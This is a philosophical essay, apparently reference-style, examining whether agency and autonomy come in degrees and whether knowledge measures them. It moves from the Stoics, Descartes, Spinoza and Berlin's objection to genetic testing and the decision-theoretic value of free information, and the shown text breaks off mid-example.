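# Whether agency and autonomy come in degrees, and whether knowledge measures them

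## What it means for agency or autonomy to come in degrees

Agency is the capacity to act. Autonomy, in people, is the capacity to govern oneself by motives and reasons that are one's own. Some philosophers treat both as all-or-nothing. Many others accept gradualism, the view that a being can have more or less of them. On this view, an adult has more agency than a toddler, and one adult may be more autonomous than another.

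Gradualism is often paired with the stronger "epistemic measure claim", which holds that an agent's knowledge and understanding determine how much agency or autonomy it has. Gradualism could be true even if the epistemic measure claim is false, and most arguments for the first do not support the second. The epistemic measure claim has a long history in the philosophy of freedom, and it appeals to anyone who has to decide whether a sixteen-year-old may refuse treatment or whether a piece of software counts as an agent.

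### Acting and being able to act

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and "agency" as the exercise of that capacity. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, uses "agency" for the capacity itself, which someone can have without using it. A person who has fainted is still an agent. If somebody grabs her arm and moves it, she is not the agent of that movement, but she is still the kind of being that acts.

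Ferrero's usage is better for questions of degree, because the capacity for agency and its exercise can differ in degree. A concert pianist groping for her alarm clock at six in the morning exercises agency only weakly, but that doesn't show how much of it she has. The two are easy to confuse. As O'Brien remarks in *Intentional agency*, philosophers have put more energy into understanding intentional actions than into understanding the agents capable of them.

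What counts as acting? The usual answer, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson in the middle of the last century, is the standard conception. It explains action by way of intentional action, and it ties acting intentionally closely to acting for a reason. Suppose you turn on the light and so alert a burglar you didn't know was there. You turned on the light intentionally. You also alerted the burglar, and that was something you did, but only because it came with something you did on purpose. An agent, on this conception, is a being that can act intentionally. (The standard *theory* adds a causal story, on which the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions bring about the movement in the right way. One can accept the conception and reject the theory.)

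Taken strictly, the standard conception gives a yes-or-no test, but gradualists can still recognise kinds of agency both below and above intentional action. Below it, some philosophers recognise a "minimal agency" that even bacteria have, since a bacterium regulates its interactions with its surroundings and maintains itself. Above it are more refined kinds, such as self-controlled or autonomous agency. In *A Gradualist Metaphysics of Agency*, Aguilar and Buckareff (2015) apply the notion about as widely as anyone. Suppose you finish a meal and walk to the corner store for a beer, while your cat finishes his and washes his face. On their view, you both act intentionally, and even the digestion going on in each of you counts as a very modest quasi-agency. They admit that this is controversial, since some theorists deny that a cat can be a true agent and others insist that nobody is doing anything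 in digestion.

Putting these cases in order doesn't show that they differ in amount. Ferrero asks whether more complex kinds of agency add new powers to the simpler ones, which keep working as before, or whether the new powers transform the old. If reasoning changes what it is to want something, then a person doesn't just have a cat's powers plus some others, and a single scale for both may measure two different things.

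### Autonomy, freedom and knowledge

Autonomy in people differs from freedom, which is having options open and being able to choose among them. Autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), concerns whether the desires and values that move a person are independent and authentically hers. A prisoner who wants to go home may be fully autonomous in wanting it, though he is not free to go. A woman whom a cult has skilfully manipulated may have every option open to her and take none of them, for motives that are hardly her own.

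Most accounts of autonomy require competence (rational thought, self-control) and authenticity, which often means that the person could reflect on her desires and stand by them. Each can vary in degree. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, agents develop the capacity for critical reflection to differing degrees. A person's autonomy can also vary from one part of life to another. The standard example is an addicted smoker who runs the rest of her life well but cannot control her smoking. Asking how autonomous she is may therefore mean asking about her life as a whole or only about her smoking.

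In engineering, by contrast, a machine is autonomous to the extent that it operates without human intervention, so a robot vacuum cleaner counts as autonomous even though it has no motives of its own. This sense matters for language models, which are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can thereby write and answer questions. A language-model agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, and a goal to pursue over many steps. If its operator stops requiring a person to approve each purchase, the agent becomes more autonomous in the engineering sense, though nothing inside it has changed. "Agency" also has a technical sense. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, uses it to mean goal-directedness: behaving as if trying to steer the world in some direction. This requires less than the standard conception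 does, at least if acting for reasons takes more than behaving as if one has a goal.

Finally, epistemic capacity is the ability to gain, hold and use knowledge and understanding, including knowledge of oneself. A person can have these abilities to different degrees, as when someone with a superb memory cannot apply what they remember.

### Four structures behind "more" and "less"

Grammar is a poor guide to whether a property has degrees. In *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, Lee and Mankowitz describe a gradable adjective as one that takes expressions like "more" and "slightly" and goes with a property that has degrees. "Autonomous" easily takes such expressions. "Agent" is a noun, and "agent-ier" is no better than "law-ier", which Hedden and Nebel (2024) use in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* as an example of a comparative nobody uses. But they point out that "more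 lawlike" is good English. "More of an agent" is too. It is more useful to ask what structure in the world such phrases could describe, and there are at least four candidates.

If agency has a single scale, it works like height, where any two people are the same height or one is taller. An ordinal scale gives only the order. An interval scale, like Celsius, also makes differences comparable, and a ratio scale, like mass, has a real zero, so that "twice as much" makes sense. Someone who thinks agency has a single scale needs to say which type it is. One way to get a scale is to compare agents with an ideal. Millgram (2019), in *Bounded Agency*, observes that recent work mostly tries to describe an ideal agent, one that is always and completely an agent, and then understands real agents as falling short of it. But agents can fall short of an ideal in different ways, so comparing them with it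 need not place them all on a single scale.

A word can have a threshold even when the property it describes comes in degrees. Some people are tall and others aren't, although height is continuous. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden give the general form: one object on the ordering sets the standard, and the word applies to everything that ranks at least as high. Autonomy often works like this. Philosophers distinguish basic autonomy, which most adults have and which protects them from other people running their lives, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches. Two adults can both have the basic status in full while one is much nearer the ideal. John Rawls called a property that works this way a range property.

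Even if agency and autonomy come in degrees, that doesn't settle how much of either is enough to count as an agent or as autonomous. Anderson's *Regimes of Autonomy* (2014) compares being autonomous to being able to drive a car: it is a status that people claim and contest, and disputes about the criteria are really disputes about whole packages of thresholds, entitlements and institutions. A graded view doesn't lower the threshold either. Godfrey-Smith's *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) defends a graded view of felt experience against the worry that it makes plants and bacteria conscious, replying that people who call height graded aren't arguing that many more people are tall. Similarly, someone who thinks agency comes in degrees needn't count thermostats as agents.

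Godfrey-Smith adds that the comparison with height is misleading in one respect, because height has a single numerical scale and experience may not. Experience could come in many varieties that differ by small steps in several directions. Some theorists of autonomy likewise prefer to treat it as having separable dimensions rather than as all-or-nothing. An agent that is higher than another on every dimension has more autonomy, but if each is higher on some dimension, the dimensions alone don't determine which has more.

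**A vague boundary with no scale.** Agency could have unclear cases at its edge without differing in amount among the clear ones. Someone standing in a doorway is neither clearly in the room nor clearly out of it, but that doesn't make a man by the far wall more in the room than a woman in the middle. Ferrero's examples of unclear cases, sneezing and acting under a compulsion, are borderline *exercises* of agency. The person who sneezes is still clearly an agent, whereas a newborn might be a borderline one. Schwitzgebel's *Borderline consciousness* makes a parallel case for experience that is neither determinately present nor determinately absent. Borderline cases alone prove only that the boundary is blurred, though they are often offered as proof of gradualism.

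### A worked example

Suppose agency depends on knowledge and self-control, and that someone has managed to score three agents from 0 to 10 on each.

| Agent | Knowledge | Self-control | Total, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

A and B both score higher than C on knowledge and on self-control, so C ranks last however the two are weighted. A knows more than B but has less self-control, so their order depends on the weights. If knowledge has a weight of 0.7 and self-control 0.3, A leads by 7.2 to 5.2. If the weights are reversed, B leads by 6.8 to 4.8, and at equal weights they tie at 6. The scores give no basis for choosing the weights, so these precise totals don't settle whether A or B ranks higher.

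A worse problem is that adding up weighted scores assumes that the gaps between them mean something. If the knowledge scores give only an order, A's 9 could just as well have been a 5, since 5, 4, 3 ranks the agents exactly as 9, 4, 3 does. With the weights still at 0.7 and 0.3, A's total then falls to 4.4 while B's stays at 5.2, so B overtakes A although no agent's knowledge has changed. Hedden and Nebel worry that the dimensions of a single concept may have different types of scale, some merely ordinal and some richer. They argue that overall comparisons are still possible, but they don't claim to have a general method for making them.

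The ordering of A and B may be incomplete, so that neither is at least as much of an agent as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards a different view of such cases, on which one of the two does rank at least as high as the other, but it is vague which, because usage permits several ways of combining the dimensions. Their argument uses small steps. If B's self-control stays at 8 while its knowledge rises bit by bit from 4 to 9, B ends up with clearly more agency than A, since it then matches A's knowledge and far exceeds A's self-control. Yet no single step seems to put B ahead, just as no single added millimetre seems to make someone tall. On either view, the comparison has no sharp answer until someone picks a way of combining the scores.

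Whether something counts as an agent can be clearer than how it ranks against others. Suppose the pass mark is a total of 4.5. A and B pass under both weightings and C fails under both, so one could be sure that A and B are agents and C isn't, without knowing which of A and B is more of an agent. If we only need to know which things are agents, the disagreement over weights may not matter. It matters a great deal if the pass mark is 6, because the weighting then determines which of A and B passes.

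### What the epistemic measure claim needs

Gradualism is only the view that agency, or autonomy, can be greater or smaller. A gradualist might grade agents by self-control, or by how far ahead they can plan, without giving knowledge a special place. Aguilar and Buckareff's range of cases, from digestion to a trip to the store, doesn't depend on ranking anyone by what they know.

The epistemic measure claim can also be true if gradualism is false. Davidson thought that only beings with a language have the kind of beliefs and desires that intentional action requires. Suppose someone went further and held that understanding a language is also enough for agency, and that everyone who understands one is an agent to the same extent. Epistemic capacity would then determine how much agency a being has, but every being would have either full agency or none.

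The epistemic measure claim is true only if it meets three conditions. One is monotonicity, the condition that more epistemic capacity never means less agency. Most people would grant that extra knowledge doesn't make someone less of an agent *if everything else stays the same*, and any weighting in the example that counts knowledge positively is consistent with that. Monotonicity is a stronger claim because it omits this qualification. A knows more than B, so monotonicity implies that A has at least as much agency as B, whatever B's self-control, which rules out the weighting that put B ahead. The qualified claim is plausible, but it doesn't support the unqualified one.

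Sufficiency implies that two agents with equal epistemic capacity have equal agency. If we add an agent D to the example, with 9 for knowledge and 8 for self-control, D knows as much as A and has far more control over itself, but would count as having only the same agency. Similarly, two doctors might know the same things about nicotine and about themselves, though one of them cannot stop smoking. If that doctor has less autonomy with respect to smoking, knowledge alone doesn't determine how much autonomy someone has. A defender can reply that the smoker must lack some understanding, but without independent support, that reply makes sufficiency true by definition.

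Together, monotonicity and sufficiency give knowledge all the weight, and a theorem of Kenneth Arrow's shows precisely how unusual that is. Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining voters' rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden extend the theorem to concepts, with dimensions in place of voters. Suppose each dimension gives only an order, and the orders can't be compared with one another. We want a complete and consistent overall ranking of three or more things, whatever the orders are. A thing that is higher on every dimension should rank higher overall, and the comparison of any two things should depend only on how those two stand on each dimension. The only methods that meet these conditions make one dimension a dictator, which means that whenever one thing is higher on that dimension, it is higher overall.

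A strict version of the epistemic measure claim, on which more knowledge always means more agency, makes knowledge the dictator. This version is consistent and produces a ranking, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden find the ban on dictators reasonable for most adjectives, because without it the other dimensions could do no more than break ties. Under Sufficiency, self-control can't even break ties. Epistemic capacity also has parts of its own, so the defender still has to combine dimensions. The defender must say, for example, whether someone who knows a lot about the world but little about herself has more epistemic capacity than someone who knows a lot about herself but little about the world.

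The remaining condition is that knowledge constitutes agency and is not merely evidence of it. If every tree in a forest grows one ring a year, two trees with the same number of rings are the same age, but the rings are only evidence of age. Knowledge may likewise be only evidence of agency. People who can travel, try things and recover from their mistakes tend to learn a lot, so their knowledge may be an effect of their agency. Lee's *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023) addresses the corresponding question of what makes a property with degrees count as degrees *of consciousness*, and the answer there depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. Similarly, a correlation between knowledge and agency can't show that knowledge constitutes agency without a theory of what agency is. The correlation may still be good enough for practical purposes, as ring counts are, but it can fail, just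 as ring counts mislead when a tree grows two rings in one year.

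## The view that knowledge makes us freer, and Isaiah Berlin's objection

The Stoics and the rationalists of the seventeenth century held that knowledge sets people free, and the epistemic measure claim descends from their arguments. By "freedom" they mostly meant something close to autonomy, and they cared less about how many options a person has. Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford philosopher and historian of ideas, objected in 1964 that they had mistaken one good thing for another.

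### The Stoics: only the wise are free

Suppose you are afraid of losing your job. The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, held that your fear includes the judgement that losing the job would be bad for you. They thought this judgement false, because only a person's own virtue and vice are good or bad for her. While you believe it, anyone who can sack you can use your fear to control you. If you knew what is good, and no threat could shake that knowledge, nobody would have this power over you. Diogenes Laertius, in *The Cynics and Stoics*, reports that the school defined freedom as the power to act independently, which only the wise have, and slavery as the lack of that power.

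The Stoics held that wisdom has no degrees. Their sage is morally and intellectually perfect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and everyone who falls short is a slave. Plutarch, writing some four centuries after the school began, reports their comparison in *De communibus notitiis adversus Stoicos*. A man an arm's length below the surface of the sea is drowning just as much as one who has sunk five hundred fathoms, and likewise someone who has nearly reached wisdom is still a fool.

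This follows from the Stoic view that to know something is to grasp it so securely that no argument could dislodge it. If you have a thousand true beliefs and one false one, a clever opponent may be able to use the false one to talk you out of the others, so none of them is secure enough to count as knowledge in the full sense.

The drowning man illustrates the view well but is a poor argument for it, because it assumes that freedom is like being out of the water. If freedom is more like being able to see, it can increase gradually, as a diver's sight does when he rises through murky water. The Stoics themselves found it hard to do without degrees. They spoke of people making progress towards wisdom, and Plutarch complains in *De Stoicorum repugnantiis*, his catalogue of their contradictions, that Chrysippus, the school's third head, denied that any vice is greater than another despite having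 written many things to the contrary.

So the Stoics accept the epistemic measure claim and reject gradualism. Monotonicity holds on their view because a fool who learns something has no freedom to lose. Sufficiency also holds, because two equally wise people are equally free. But the measure has only two values, and the Stoics admit that almost nobody has ever reached the higher one. We therefore can't use it to determine whether a well-informed adult is freer than a child.

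### Descartes: indifference as the lowest grade of freedom

René Descartes thought that freedom comes in degrees. In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), he asks how a person created by a good God can make mistakes. He answers that our will reaches further than our understanding, so we can affirm things we don't clearly perceive, and we go wrong when we do. When we perceive something clearly, the will follows of its own accord. His example is his discovery that he must exist, since he is thinking. He couldn't help judging this to be true, although nothing outside him forced him to.

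On this view you don't need to be able to go either way in order to be free. In the Fourth Meditation Descartes calls the indifference of someone who has no reason to prefer one side "the lowest grade of liberty", and blames it on a lack of knowledge. Take a woman choosing between two unlabelled bottles, one of medicine and one of poison. She can pick either, but she has nothing to go by. Once she has labels to read she won't seriously consider the poison, and Descartes would say that she now chooses more freely. (Susan Wolf later built a theory of responsibility on a related idea.)

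The first of three complications is that Descartes defines freedom twice in the same passage, first as the power to do a thing or not do it, and then, correcting himself, as being moved by what the intellect presents without feeling any outside force. In *Cartesian Autonomy*, John Cottingham starts from the apparent conflict between these definitions and points to a less modern side of Descartes, on which the will works properly when it passively accepts what the light of truth makes irresistible. It is odd to call something so passive the highest freedom. In a letter of 1645, Descartes even allows that we can hold back from a good we clearly know, if we think it good to prove our freedom by doing so. He says that greater freedom may lie in using this power, and if so, that greater freedom doesn't come from knowing more.

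Descartes's account of God also complicates the view that knowledge makes us freer. As Kaufman explains in *Infimus gradus libertatis?* (2003), Descartes held that indifference is the lowest grade of human freedom and yet the essence of God's. On his account, God creates the truths of mathematics and morals, so no truth existed beforehand for him to follow. If that is right, being guided by knowledge is the best freedom for creatures who find the truth already settled, but it isn't what freedom is in general.

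Finally, Descartes thought that the will is a single indivisible thing, so everyone has it equally, and only our use of it can be better or worse. On this view, the woman with the labels uses her will better than before, but she doesn't have more of it.

### Spinoza and Leibniz: freedom in proportion to understanding

Spinoza's *Ethics*, published posthumously in 1677, gives the fullest statement of the epistemic measure claim. Spinoza calls a thing the "adequate cause" of an effect if you could understand the effect completely through that thing alone. I act when I am the adequate cause of what happens, and I undergo something when I am only part of its cause. An adequate idea is complete and clear, while an inadequate one is a fragment, like a conclusion without its premises.

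Spinoza combines these definitions in the first proposition of *Ethics* III. My mind alone is enough to explain whatever follows from an adequate idea in it, so in that case I act. An inadequate idea is a fragment, and what follows from it depends partly on the outside things that would complete it, so in that case I am acted on. The mind is therefore active so far as it has adequate ideas and passive so far as it has inadequate ones. Spinoza adds in a corollary that the more adequate ideas the mind has, the more active it is. In the demonstration of Proposition 3, he concludes that the mind's actions come from adequate ideas alone.

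In Part V he applies this to the emotions. He thinks a passion is a confused idea, so it stops being a passion when a person forms a clear idea of it (Proposition 3). The better she knows an emotion, the more control she has over it (the corollary). For example, a man who is furious with a new colleague might work out that he slept badly and that the colleague clears his throat the way the man's elder brother does. He may still feel hot and restless, but he no longer thinks of the colleague as the cause, and what he does next depends more on himself.

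For Spinoza, a person's freedom depends on how much of her mind consists of adequate ideas, not on how much information she has. Someone who spends the day reading alarming headlines collects many fragments of information, some of them true, and may end the day more passive than she began. Spinoza also argues, in Part IV, that a true judgement about good and evil cannot restrain an emotion merely by being true, but must be felt more strongly than the emotion it opposes.

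The case of the two equally informed doctors, only one of whom can stop smoking, is less of a problem for Spinoza. On his view a craving is a confused idea, so the doctor who can't stop has more inadequate ideas than her colleague, and the two aren't epistemically equal. This is better than simply insisting that the smoker must be missing something, because it follows from Spinoza's general theory that every passion is a kind of confusion, but it requires accepting that theory. If a craving is partly a bodily urge that remains after the confusion is gone, the two doctors can understand equally well and still differ in self-control.

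Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, in his *Theodicy* (1710), gave knowledge a smaller official role. He names three conditions of freedom: intelligence, meaning clear knowledge of what the agent is deliberating about; spontaneity, meaning that the action starts from the agent; and contingency, meaning that doing otherwise would involve no contradiction. He says motives incline us without necessitating what we do. He calls intelligence the soul of freedom and the other two conditions its body. He also holds that intelligence comes in degrees, and that we escape bondage to the passions to the extent that our knowledge is distinct.

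Leibniz sets three conditions for freedom, so intelligence should not be sufficient, because someone could be perfectly intelligent and lack spontaneity. But he also holds that every soul produces all its own states and is therefore perfectly spontaneous. That leaves intelligence as the condition that varies among actual people, which puts him close to Spinoza in practice. Anyone who gives up his theory of the soul has to allow that people differ in spontaneity too, and then clear knowledge alone no longer determines how free they are.

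Spinoza, unlike the Stoics, accepts gradualism as well as the epistemic measure claim. He agrees with them that confusion enslaves people, but he thinks a person who clears up one confusion out of fifty is already a little freer. This makes his version much more useful for comparing people. It also makes it easier to attack, because it implies that each gain in understanding brings a gain in freedom, which the Stoics never had to claim about anyone short of a sage.

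### Berlin's argument

Berlin set out his objection in "From Hope and Fear Set Free", his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, which appeared in 1964. He was no enemy of self-knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he thought that the goal of philosophy was to help people understand themselves, so that they could act in the open instead of in the dark. What he denied was that understanding and freedom always grow together. His argument runs roughly like this:

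1. How free someone is depends on which doors are open to her, whether or not she wants to go through them.
2. Knowledge opens some doors, because ignorance, delusion and motives we don't recognise are obstacles, and some of these disappear when we understand them.
3. Other knowledge only tells us that a door is shut.
4. Some knowledge shuts a door, because some of our abilities depend on our not knowing certain things.
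5. Nothing guarantees that the doors knowledge opens outnumber or outweigh the ones it shuts.
6. So knowledge doesn't always make us freer, unless we define freedom as a kind of knowledge.

Berlin supports the first premise with the example of a slave whose master has trained him to love his enslavement. The slave can now do everything he wants, but this makes him more content without making him freer. If freedom were just the absence of obstacles to our wishes, we could free people by getting them to want less. Berlin thinks the Stoics made this mistake. The frightened employee who stops caring about her job has found some peace but is no freer, because her employer can still sack her.

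For the third premise, Berlin imagines discovering that he can't do something he had always thought he could. He will be more rational, since he will stop beating his head against a wall, but there may be walls everywhere, and he may himself be a stone that dreams of being free. Spinoza had used the same image in a letter, writing that a thrown stone that became conscious would believe it was flying by choice. In an interview two decades later, Berlin (1983) gave a plainer example. Learning that you have cancer is useful, but "it does not liberate", and you might have been happier not knowing.

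He uses artists as examples for the fourth premise. In the same interview he wonders what Dostoevsky or Kafka would have written if a competent psychoanalyst had treated them, and what Beethoven would have composed if he had gone through analysis in his youth. He more or less admits that this is speculation, and analysis might not have harmed Beethoven's music. But the premise is true if understanding would damage even one ability in one person.

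The third and fourth premises count against different claims. The cancer patient's knowledge doesn't add to her freedom, which refutes the view that knowledge *always increases* freedom, as Spinoza seems to think adequate knowledge does. Her case is compatible with monotonicity, which requires only that more knowledge never means *less* freedom. Only the artists and people like them count against monotonicity.

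A defender of the tradition could argue that the cancer patient does become freer, because she can now put her affairs in order, see her sister and skip a treatment that would only make her sick. Berlin could answer that all of these options were already open to her. But if freedom depends only on which options are open, a prisoner who wrongly believes his unlocked cell is locked is as free as his guard, and telling him the truth doesn't make him any freer. Berlin partly accepts this. He writes that a man who doesn't know his legal rights still has them, though they are useless to him, but he also treats the ignorance as a closed door on the way to other doors that are open. It is simpler to say that freedom requires both open options and the ability to choose among them. The prisoner then gains freedom when he learns that his cell is unlocked. The patient gains some too, although she loses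 her hope of a cure and the news can't give her the option of getting well.

Berlin's larger worry is determinism. Suppose that psychology advanced until it could explain all our decisions by natural laws. Knowing this would give us no new alternatives, and would show that we had never had any in the sense that matters to him. Resolving to act differently might come to seem as futile as commanding the tide. A Spinozist won't be troubled, because he thinks freedom means acting from one's own nature and understanding, which doesn't require alternatives and is possible in a determined world.

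The two sides are partly talking about different things, as Berlin himself says. He thinks the tradition's thinkers conflate freedom, rationality, self-control and peace of mind because they assume that all good things must fit together, and he calls this belief one of the least plausible that profound thinkers have ever held. He is right if freedom means having options, but his examples of the patient and the head-banger don't settle the question about autonomy, since a person with few options may still govern herself well within them.

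### Hampshire on knowing the causes of one's own mind

Stuart Hampshire made the best modern case for Spinoza's view. In his essay, Berlin cites Hampshire's (1960) British Academy lecture on Spinoza. In *Freedom of Mind*, a lecture he gave in 1965, Hampshire (1967) explains how knowledge of causes could free someone even if every state of mind has a physical explanation.

Suppose a man believes there is a lectern in the next room because a hypnotist told him so. If you refute his reasons, he finds new ones and goes on believing. But if he learns that the hypnotist's suggestion fully explains his belief, he has to ask himself whether the suggestion is any evidence of a lectern. While he is asking, he is only *inclined* to believe in the lectern and no longer strictly believes in it. If he decides that hypnotists' suggestions have no connection with what is in the room, the inclination may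 persist, but he no longer takes it as a reason.

Learning the cause of a belief can also strengthen the belief. Hampshire mentions a connoisseur who can date a work of art on sight but can't explain how. If she discovers which clues she has been responding to, and finds them reliable, she gains a reason to trust her eye and a way to detect its mistakes when the clues are missing. In both cases the new knowledge becomes part of the explanation of what the person believes from then on, whereas explaining a stone's fall doesn't change how it falls.

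Hampshire thinks this follows from what belief is, and he illustrates a consequence with an imaginary experiment. An advertiser wants to learn which stimuli make people believe they have some physical weakness and need a tonic. He can vary whatever he likes, but he must not tell his subjects what he is doing, because they could then report only that they were inclined to believe it, not that they believed it. This is the most persuasive part of Hampshire's case, because much manipulation works only on people who don't know about it, and telling them gives them back a decision that somebody else was making for them.

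The same goes for emotions. Hampshire asks us to suppose that scientists found that anger depends entirely on a certain bodily state, and that angry people invent reasons for it. He thinks this extremely unlikely, since arguments do sometimes calm us down. But even if it were true, we wouldn't be helpless. A man who knew it would treat his rage at Jones as a sign of his bodily state, much as he treats a bruise, and would decide afresh what he thought of Jones.

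Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard ran an experiment in 1975 that bears on how well this works in practice. They asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores unrelated to their performance. Even after learning that the scores were invented, participants who had received high scores still tended to think they were good at the task, and those who had received low scores still tended to think they were bad at it. Learning the cause of the belief did not reduce it to a mere inclination. But when the experimenters also explained how such impressions persist after the evidence for them is discredited, the false self-assessments mostly disappeared. This gives Hampshire some support, because knowing why a belief persists seems to help even if knowing where it came from may not be enough.

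Berlin would still have two replies. The first is that Hampshire's mechanism works only on states that depend on what we think about them, such as beliefs, fears and intentions, and a tumour isn't one of these. In his review of Hampshire's book on freedom, Aiken (1967) separates Hampshire's Spinozist view, that people reach self-mastery by knowing the causes of their passions, from his "Baconian" view, that knowing the laws of nature increases our power and our freedom of choice. (Francis Bacon held that human knowledge and human power amount to the same thing.) The cancer case is a problem only for the Baconian view, because knowing how an untreatable disease works gives the patient no power over it. Hampshire may well be right about her terror of the disease.

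The other reply uses one of Hampshire's own examples. A man feels confident that he is performing superbly, then comes to believe that his confidence came entirely from a pill. He loses the confidence and is left with, at most, a certain tranquillity. Hampshire rightly takes this to show that knowledge changes the state it explains. But if the man is a violinist who can only get through a concerto when he feels confident, he has also lost the ability to play it. He is better informed but less capable, which is the kind of case Berlin's fourth premise needed.

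Hampshire (1975), in *Freedom of the Individual*, claims that someone who learns more about the causes of her states of mind becomes "more free", because what she achieves will in general match more closely what she sets out to do. This is a strange measure of freedom. If a woman has ten plans and drops the four she learns are hopeless, her success rate rises from 60 to 100 per cent, but she can still do only the same six things, unless the time she saves lets her do a seventh. Berlin's contented slave also achieves everything he sets out to do. But Hampshire allows for exceptions by saying "in general", and his fuller claim is about control over one's own life. He is surely right that the woman has more control over hers once she stops wasting effort.

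### The right not to know

Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited illness that gradually destroys a person's ability to move and think, usually starting in their thirties or forties. Each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting the gene. A reliable test has existed since 1993, but there is no cure, and most people at risk choose not to be tested. Are they giving up some of their freedom by not finding out?

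The law tends to protect a person's choice not to know. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997 requires doctors to respect a person's wish not to learn information about her health, and UNESCO's declaration on the human genome, from the same year, covers genetic results in particular. Philosophers are more divided. Rosamond Rhodes (1998), in *Genetic Links, Family Ties, and Social Bonds*, argues that autonomy can't be the basis of a right to stay ignorant, because an autonomous person has to take relevant facts into account. Somebody who stays ignorant while deciding whether to have children, or whether to spend ten years training as a surgeon, would be making the largest decisions of her life without facts that bear on them.

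In *The right not to know* (2004), Roberto Andorno appeals to autonomy to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that a person who considers what the test could tell her and decides not to find out is exercising her autonomy, and that a doctor who tells her anyway takes that decision away from her. He sets two limits on this. Doctors shouldn't assume that a patient wants to remain ignorant unless she has said so, and they may override her wish when disclosure would save someone else from serious harm.

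Rhodes could reply that a person can use her autonomy to give some of it up, as when a man freely signs away his right to leave a monastery. Having chosen this doesn't make him any freer to leave. The comparison doesn't quite fit the woman who declines the test, because she knows her risk is one in two, can plan for both outcomes, and can change her mind next week. She may also know herself well enough to predict that a bad result would leave her unable to plan anything. That prediction is knowledge too, and on Hampshire's view it is the kind that matters most.

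Wiggins and colleagues (1992), in *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, followed Canadians who had gone for testing. A year later, even those who had learned that their risk was higher were less depressed than those whose risk the test had left unclear. So the common fear that bad news will crush people looks exaggerated, at least for those who ask for it. The people who stayed away may have had good reason to. Berlin would also distinguish low spirits from a lack of freedom.

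A harmful variant of the gene BRCA1 gives a woman a better than even chance of breast cancer during her life. She can have frequent scans or preventive surgery, but if she doesn't know about the variant, she has no particular reason to choose either. The news therefore gives her a choice she couldn't sensibly have made before. For the woman at risk of Huntington's, the news mostly settles questions rather than giving her new choices. Even her decision about children needn't depend on it, because some fertility clinics will test a couple's embryos for the Huntington's gene and implant only unaffected ones, without telling the parents whether any embryo carried it.

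Knowledge can also take an option away from her. Under the code that the British government agreed with insurers in 2018, an insurer may ask for a predictive genetic test result only for Huntington's disease, and only for life cover above £500,000. A woman who hasn't taken the test has no result to declare, although the insurer may still ask about her family's medical history. If she tests positive, she may no longer be able to get the policy at a price she can afford.

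These cases are easier to judge if we separate having the knowledge from being made to have it. Suppose the woman who declined the test overhears a nurse reading out her result. Nobody has deliberately overruled her, so any loss of autonomy comes from the knowledge itself. She has probably lost none if she takes the news calmly and makes better plans, but she has lost a great deal if she can't concentrate on anything else for two years, even though she knows more. Andorno's argument shows that doctors shouldn't force such news on people, but not that having the news makes a person less autonomous.

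### Which version of monotonicity survives

The violinist and the woman who loses her insurance are counterexamples to the claim that more knowledge never makes us less free, and the woman who can't concentrate is a counterexample to the same claim about autonomy. A defender could insist that none of them had *real* understanding, since a Spinozist sage would play the concerto without the confidence. Perhaps he would, but the defender is now making a claim about what perfect knowledge would do for a perfect person, rather than what knowledge does for people. The Stoics had already shown that such a claim tells us little about anyone else.

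The qualified version is better. If a person's options and other abilities stay the same, learning something does not make her less free or autonomous. This claim isn't trivial, since it would be false if knowledge were a burden in itself. It is also close to what decision theorists prove about free information for an ideally rational chooser. Often the person will gain something, because she can choose among the same options with a better idea of what they are.

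Berlin could accept this version, since he grants that knowledge removes obstacles, and his artists don't meet its condition that a person's other abilities stay intact. Hampshire gives a reason to expect people to become more autonomous when they learn what causes their own beliefs and desires, because they can then decide whether to go along with them. But whether a piece of knowledge leaves someone's other abilities intact depends on the person and what they learn, and nobody can work that out from the concept of knowledge.

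Even where the qualified version holds, it does not support the claim that knowledge is sufficient. The woman with the BRCA1 variant and the woman with the Huntington's gene may understand their genes and themselves equally well, but only the first can do much about what she has learned.

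## What information adds to choice and control

Decision theorists have proved a theorem close to the qualified version of monotonicity, but it concerns how well a rational chooser can expect to do. Physicists and computer scientists have proved others about information and control. These theorems don't measure agency or autonomy directly, but they give exact conditions under which knowledge helps.

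### Why free information can't hurt an ideal chooser

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed in 1957 about a racehorse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given everything else you know as well. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, both figures are correct relative to their own evidence, so Ayer asked why you should bet on the basis of the second. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that a rational chooser never expects to do worse by making a free observation before she decides. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved much the same in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931.

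A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. A bet on the box with the prize pays 10, a bet on the other box pays 0, and a safe option pays 6 wherever the prize is. Without further information, a bet is worth 5 on average, so the chooser takes the safe option. If she gets a free tip from someone who is right 80 per cent of the time, following it is worth 8 on average. If the tipster is right only 60 per cent of the time, following the tip is worth 6 on average, the same as the safe option, so the tip adds nothing.

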